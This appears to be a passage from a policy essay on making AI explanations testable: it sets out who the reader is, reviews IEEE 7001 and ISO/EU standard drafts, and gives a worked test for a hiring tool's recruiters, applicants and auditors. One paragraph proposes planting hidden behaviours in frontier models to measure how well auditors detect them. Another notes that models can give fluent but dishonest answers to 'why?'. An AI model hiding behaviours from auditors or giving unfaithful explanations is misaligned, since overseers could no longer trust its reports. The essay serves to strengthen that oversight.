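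A recruiter could pass a test of intervention by following a simple rule, such as sending every score below 50 for review. The examiner should therefore include low scores that are right and high scores that are wrong, and count needless reviews as well as missed ones. He should also test her at her normal pace, because someone who catches a fault in the second ranking of the morning may miss the same fault in the 150th.

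### Rehearsed answers

People can prepare for any test, and providers have a strong incentive to help them. A provider could teach recruiters to recite that the tool "may be less reliable for non-standard career histories". An examiner who asked about the tool's limitations would then hear the right answer from recruiters who didn't know what it meant.

Testing recruiters on unseen cases is a good defence against rehearsed answers. After the training has finished, the examiner can write new CVs, run them through the tool, and ask the recruiters to predict the results. The answers are the tool's outputs for these new CVs, so nobody can leak them in advance. A recruiter who has practised enough to predict the scores of CVs she has never seen has learned something about the tool, which is the purpose of the rule.

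Follow-up questions catch other rehearsed answers. If she says the tool is unreliable for unusual careers, the examiner can ask which of two applicants this affects and what she would do about it. He can then change a detail, for example by moving the career break from last year to ten years ago, and ask whether her answer changes. Comprehension audits of AI developers' work rely on the same kind of questioning.

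Neither defence helps if the provider gives the sampled readers better training than its customers will get. The FDA's rules for device tests deal with this by requiring realistic training and a delay before the test. An AI regulator could go further and choose the readers itself from the tool's existing users.

Expert readers are harder to sample. A provider can find 29 recruiters fairly easily, but there may not be 29 independent teams that can analyse a frontier model's internals. A regulator could instead give one team 29 models, each with a different planted behaviour. If the team found all 29 behaviours, the regulator could be 95% confident that the team would find at least 90% of similar behaviours. The regulator could not extend this result to other teams or to behaviours unlike the planted ones.

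## Drafting a requirement that names its reader

A regulator that wants to test real readers has to write the test into a rule. A complete rule would specify seven things: the population of readers, their knowledge and diligence, whether they work alone or in a team, their aids, their time and access, the task, and the pass mark. No existing standard specifies all seven, but some specify a few.

### IEEE 7001 checks for features

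The most developed scheme comes from IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. IEEE 7001 covers autonomous systems of every kind, from robot toys to software that recommends loans. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft version, which separates five groups of readers: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Two of the scales, in the shortened form for robots, look like this:

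| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual | A recording of the situation around an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and actions |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
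| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The final *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) keeps five levels of transparency for each group.

IEEE 7001 specifies the population by role and largely specifies access, since its levels list what each group receives. It distinguishes experts from non-experts but doesn't define their knowledge more precisely, and it doesn't specify the team, the time or the task. Its pass mark applies to the system's features, because an assessor only checks whether the feature for each level is demonstrably present. A robot could reach level 3 with answers that none of its users understand, even though the standard defines transparency as honest information in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder".

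A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A hiring tool with good logs for investigators and nothing for applicants would comply. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want companies to report a level for every group.

They also give the example of a fictional company that designs a cleaning robot for hospitals and records why it is not providing the higher levels. For instance, users don't need to ask the robot "why?" because it has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. A provider that has to justify what it leaves out is less likely to overlook a reader.

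### ISO/IEC TS 6254 leaves a space for the audience

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* in September 2025. It is a guide to methods and doesn't set requirements. The March 2025 draft defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. It lists possible audiences, including auditors and "AI subjects", and treats the audience's expertise as something to specify for each explanation.

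This prompts a drafter to fill in the population and the knowledge. The draft also defines simulatability, people's ability to work out a system's output in their heads, which could serve as a task. But its users still have to choose the task and set the numbers for time and the pass mark.

Its definitions also allow an explanation that leaves out the actual basis for a decision. They define a "rationale" as the information on which the system based its decision, and a "justification" as information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Expressing either one understandably counts as an explanation. An employer could therefore give a rejected applicant a clear "explanation" that had nothing to do with his score. The Court of Justice ruled this out for automated decisions when it required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".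 A rule that borrows these definitions should require the rationale.

### The European drafts on transparency and oversight

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the technical standards for the AI Act. A standard becomes harmonised once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal duties it covers. The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, which covers quality management, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

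The standards that matter most for readers are less advanced. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight in February 2026. By July there were three drafts, and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists them all as still in development.

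The transparency draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, according to the summary in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The summary identifies who must follow the standard, but not who must understand the system.

The oversight draft is more promising. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* on 7 August 2026. Its contents include reaction times, training material for the people who oversee the system, help with interpreting outputs, and testing for automation bias. These topics bear on time, aids and the task. The only competency requirements in the table of contents are for people who review biometric identifications, so the draft seems to leave open what a recruiter must know and what the pass mark is.

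DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026. According to ETUC, emergency measures from October 2025 allow a draft that passes the vote at this stage to be published without a second vote. Outsiders who wanted the draft to specify its reader more clearly may therefore have had their last chance to say so. But the quality management draft failed its first vote and attracted 1,288 comments before it was published, so a draft can still change.

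### A worked specification for the hiring tool

The following specification is an illustration. No regulator has adopted it, and a real one would need a pilot to set the numbers.

| | Recruiter | Rejected applicant | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 recruiters, drawn at random from those who use the tool | 100 people who applied for similar jobs in the past year, 50 of them with limited literacy | 2 teams from different firms, with no ties to the provider for three years |
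| Knowledge and diligence | The standard two-hour training, at least a week earlier; no statistics; normal working pace | No knowledge of AI or employment law; reads the letter once or twice | Has found at least 9 of 10 planted faults in a well-documented reference tool |
| Person or team | One person | One person | Three people, covering machine learning, statistics and discrimination law |
| Permitted aids | The tool's screens and manual | The letter alone | Any analysis software, which the team must disclose |
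| Time and access | 40 minutes, after two hours of ordinary work; 20 CVs with their scores | 10 minutes; a one-page letter and the invented applicant's true work history | 30 working days; unlimited queries, code, logs and training records |
| Task | Mark the wrong scores, without knowing that five contain planted faults | Name what lowered the score, find the factual error, and say how and by when to complain | Examine 30 copies of the tool and name the fault in each of the 22 altered ones |
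| Pass mark and judge | 45 of 50 score at least 60%; the regulator's examiner decides | 45 of 50 in each literacy group get everything right; the regulator's examiner decides | Each team names at least 21 faults and raises at most one false alarm; the regulator decides |

The recruiter's score is again the share of faults she catches minus the share of sound scores she rejects. If she catches just three of the five faults, she passes only if she rejects none of the 15 sound scores.

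If 45 out of 50 readers succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 80% of such readers can do the task. With 45 as the pass mark, a tool that 95% of recruiters could oversee would pass about 96% of the time, so a good provider is unlikely to fail by chance. A tool that 90% could oversee would pass only about 62% of the time.

If a team of auditors fails to find faults in the hiring tool, the provider will blame the team. That excuse is less convincing if the team has already found similar faults in the reference tool, which is well documented.

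### One failed test

Suppose only 34 of the 50 recruiters reach the pass mark. The examiner finds that 13 of the other 16 missed the same two planted faults, in which the tool had treated parental leave as unemployment.

He interviews the recruiters. The tool had shown "Continuity: low" beside both CVs, and the recruiters had taken this to mean that the applicants changed jobs often, so they saw no reason to open the CVs. The manual explains the label correctly, but hardly anyone had read that far.

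The provider offers to add an hour of training. The regulator could accept the offer only if every customer had to provide the same hour. A better screen would help everyone immediately. It could show "18-month gap counted as unemployment. Score 58; without the gap, 71." A recruiter who sees this knows what to check and why it matters.

The provider should also stop the software from counting parental leave as unemployment. The new screen would still be necessary, because the software may misread leave that an applicant describes in an unusual way.

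Both changes affect the other readers. The rejection letter should now mention the gap in the same terms, and the auditors should rerun their tests on career breaks because the scoring has changed. Until the provider passes a new test, it can't sell the tool to new customers, and existing customers have a second recruiter check every CV with a gap.

The new test needs 50 different recruiters and new CVs. The regulator should also limit the number of attempts. If only 80% of recruiters could do the task, the provider would have about a 5% chance of passing on a single try, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

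### Choosing the readers and paying for them

The provider should pay for the tests, since it profits from the tool. But it shouldn't choose the readers, because it would probably invite the customers who like the product most. The regulator could charge the provider a fee and draw names from its customers' staff lists. If the tool has no customers yet, the regulator could recruit people who use a competing product.

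Test readers should get a fixed payment whether or not they understand the letter, so that people who find reading difficult don't stay away.

Auditors cost much more than recruiters, because two teams of three auditors need 180 working days in total, while 50 recruiters at half a day each need 25. The regulator should assign the teams, because a provider that hired its own auditors could replace a strict team with a lenient one the following year. A small company could struggle to pay for this, so the regulator could reasonably scale the fee to turnover and reserve the full auditors' test for widely used tools.

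### Revising the level

IEEE 7001 based level 1 on what good systems already did and made the higher levels more demanding, partly by requiring features that researchers were still developing, such as a "why did you just do that?" function. Language models have since made it easy for a system to answer that question fluently, but answering it honestly is still difficult. A level that depends on such a feature can therefore become easier to reach without anyone understanding the system better.

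A level based on what readers can do is less likely to go out of date this way. It still needs occasional revision, because training improves and people get new tools. If most recruiters started using a good AI assistant, a test that banned it would be unrealistic.

Before adding an aid to the list, the regulator should check how many readers use it. A provider's prediction that everyone will soon have an assistant isn't enough. A review every three years would be reasonable, with the level fixed for each version of the tool until the provider substantially changes it. Widespread failure alone should not lower the pass mark.

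### When nobody can pass

Sometimes no available reader will pass, however well the provider writes. The consequences should depend on which reader fails.

If recruiters can't catch the tool's errors, the employer can't treat their review as a safeguard. It could still use the tool for less risky tasks, such as finding applicants a person had overlooked, but not for rejecting anyone. If applicants can't understand why they were rejected, the employer could give each of them a fresh review by someone who hasn't seen the score. This might correct many mistakes, but it wouldn't give applicants the reasons the employer may legally owe them.

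If no independent audit team can pass, the problem is more serious, because nobody outside the company can check its claims. The regulator could restrict the tool to trials in which a person makes every decision first and sees the score afterwards. For a frontier model, it could refuse to accept any safety claim that depends on evidence the auditors couldn't follow. Either response is better than quietly lowering the standard, because the failure stays on the record and gives the provider a reason to invest in better explanations.

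### Providers that name a more expert reader

Since AI rules have no equivalent of patent law's obviousness test, the regulator should set a default reader for each kind of product, such as a recruiter without statistical training. The regulator could require a provider that wants a more expert reader to prove that its customers employ such people. If the provider says that overseers need a statistics course, the regulator could check whether the 50 recruiters it draws for the test have taken one. Those who haven't would stay in the sample, and their failures would count. The provider could then sell only to employers with trained staff or write for the staff its customers already have, and either way the reader named in the rule would match the person using the product.

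### Trade secrets

Providers will object that the auditors' test exposes their code and data. They can limit the risk by letting auditors work in a secure room on the provider's premises, under a duty of confidentiality. The regulator should decide disputes about access. If a provider still withholds something, the auditors should treat any claim that depends on it as unsupported.

An applicant's letter is much less revealing. It shows how one change would have affected one score, and a competitor would need a great many such letters to copy the tool. Protecting other people's privacy is harder. The applicant may want to know why someone ranked above him, but the answer could disclose what was in that person's CV. The letter can usually avoid this by comparing his score with the cut-off, not with another applicant's score.

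### What belongs in which document

A statute should name the readers, state what each must be able to do, and decide who bears the burden of proof. It should also set the share of readers who may be unable to do so, because that is a value judgement for which elected legislators are accountable. Details that change quickly belong elsewhere, because legislation can take years to pass. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024.

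Technical standards are a good place to specify how to plant realistic faults, measure literacy, draw a sample and calculate a score. Specifying these steps takes engineering and statistical experience, and a shared method lets buyers compare products.

Technical standards are a worse place to decide how capable the reader is. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) describes technical standard setting as "an activity primarily for business and by business", and many of those businesses would benefit if a standard assumed a more capable reader. The public also can't easily see who argued for what. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission told a complainant that it couldn't share the minutes of the European AI standards committee with the public for data protection and copyright reasons. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness,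 according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" if a standard proved deficient.

Regulators' guidance is a good place to set default readers for particular products, list permitted aids and give worked examples, because a regulator can revise it quickly. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on Article 50 on 8 May 2026 (*Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act*, 2026) and the final version about ten weeks later. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), wrote guidance on human oversight to help companies until the European standards arrive. That guidance refers to the combined draft on logging, transparency and oversight, which the standards committee has since split up, so even guidance needs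 regular updating. The main weakness of guidance is that it usually isn't binding.

A laboratory's own policy suits readers inside the laboratory. It could require, for example, that two researchers from outside a team be able to explain an experiment before the laboratory relies on it. The laboratory knows its own work best and can try such a rule next month, before anyone knows enough to legislate. Because it can drop the rule just as quickly, the policy is more credible if the laboratory publishes it, reports its failures and lets an outsider check them.

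### The case for leaving the reader vague

Some lawyers would object to naming a reader at all, because a general word like "understandable" can cover a hiring tool, a surgical robot and a product nobody has invented yet. Winfield and colleagues admit that they sometimes found it hard to foresee why a group of readers would want transparency, and that they struggled to decide what to require without knowing that purpose. A drafter who guesses wrong may commit everyone to a pointless test for years.

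Precise tests also encourage providers to do well on the test and neglect whatever it doesn't measure, whereas an open standard lets a judge consider whatever went wrong.

Courts can also learn from real disputes. In the case about the €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice had an actual explanation to examine, which was easy to read but apparently wrong. A drafter working years earlier might have ordered companies to hand over the formula, as the court's expert proposed, and most people couldn't have used it. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2026) reports a comment that the same process may refine the Commission's reading of Article 50.

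This is a good argument for letting courts correct a rule, but a weaker one for having no rule. Courts only review explanations that someone challenges, and people who can't understand a letter are among the least likely to challenge it. The provider also has to design its product without knowing what a court will later demand.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a detailed rule takes more work to write, while an open standard takes more work to apply each time. A detailed rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Hiring tools reject large numbers of people in much the same way, which favours a detailed rule. Frontier models are few, and each may raise new problems, so an open duty with a named judge is probably better for them until auditors have more experience.

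A legislator can also combine the two. The statute could impose an open duty to make the hiring tool understandable to recruiters, applicants and auditors, and presume that a provider whose tool passes the specified tests has met that duty. A provider with an unusual product could prove in another way that these groups understand it. An applicant could rebut the presumption by showing that the tests missed something important, such as letters that people understood but gave the wrong reason.
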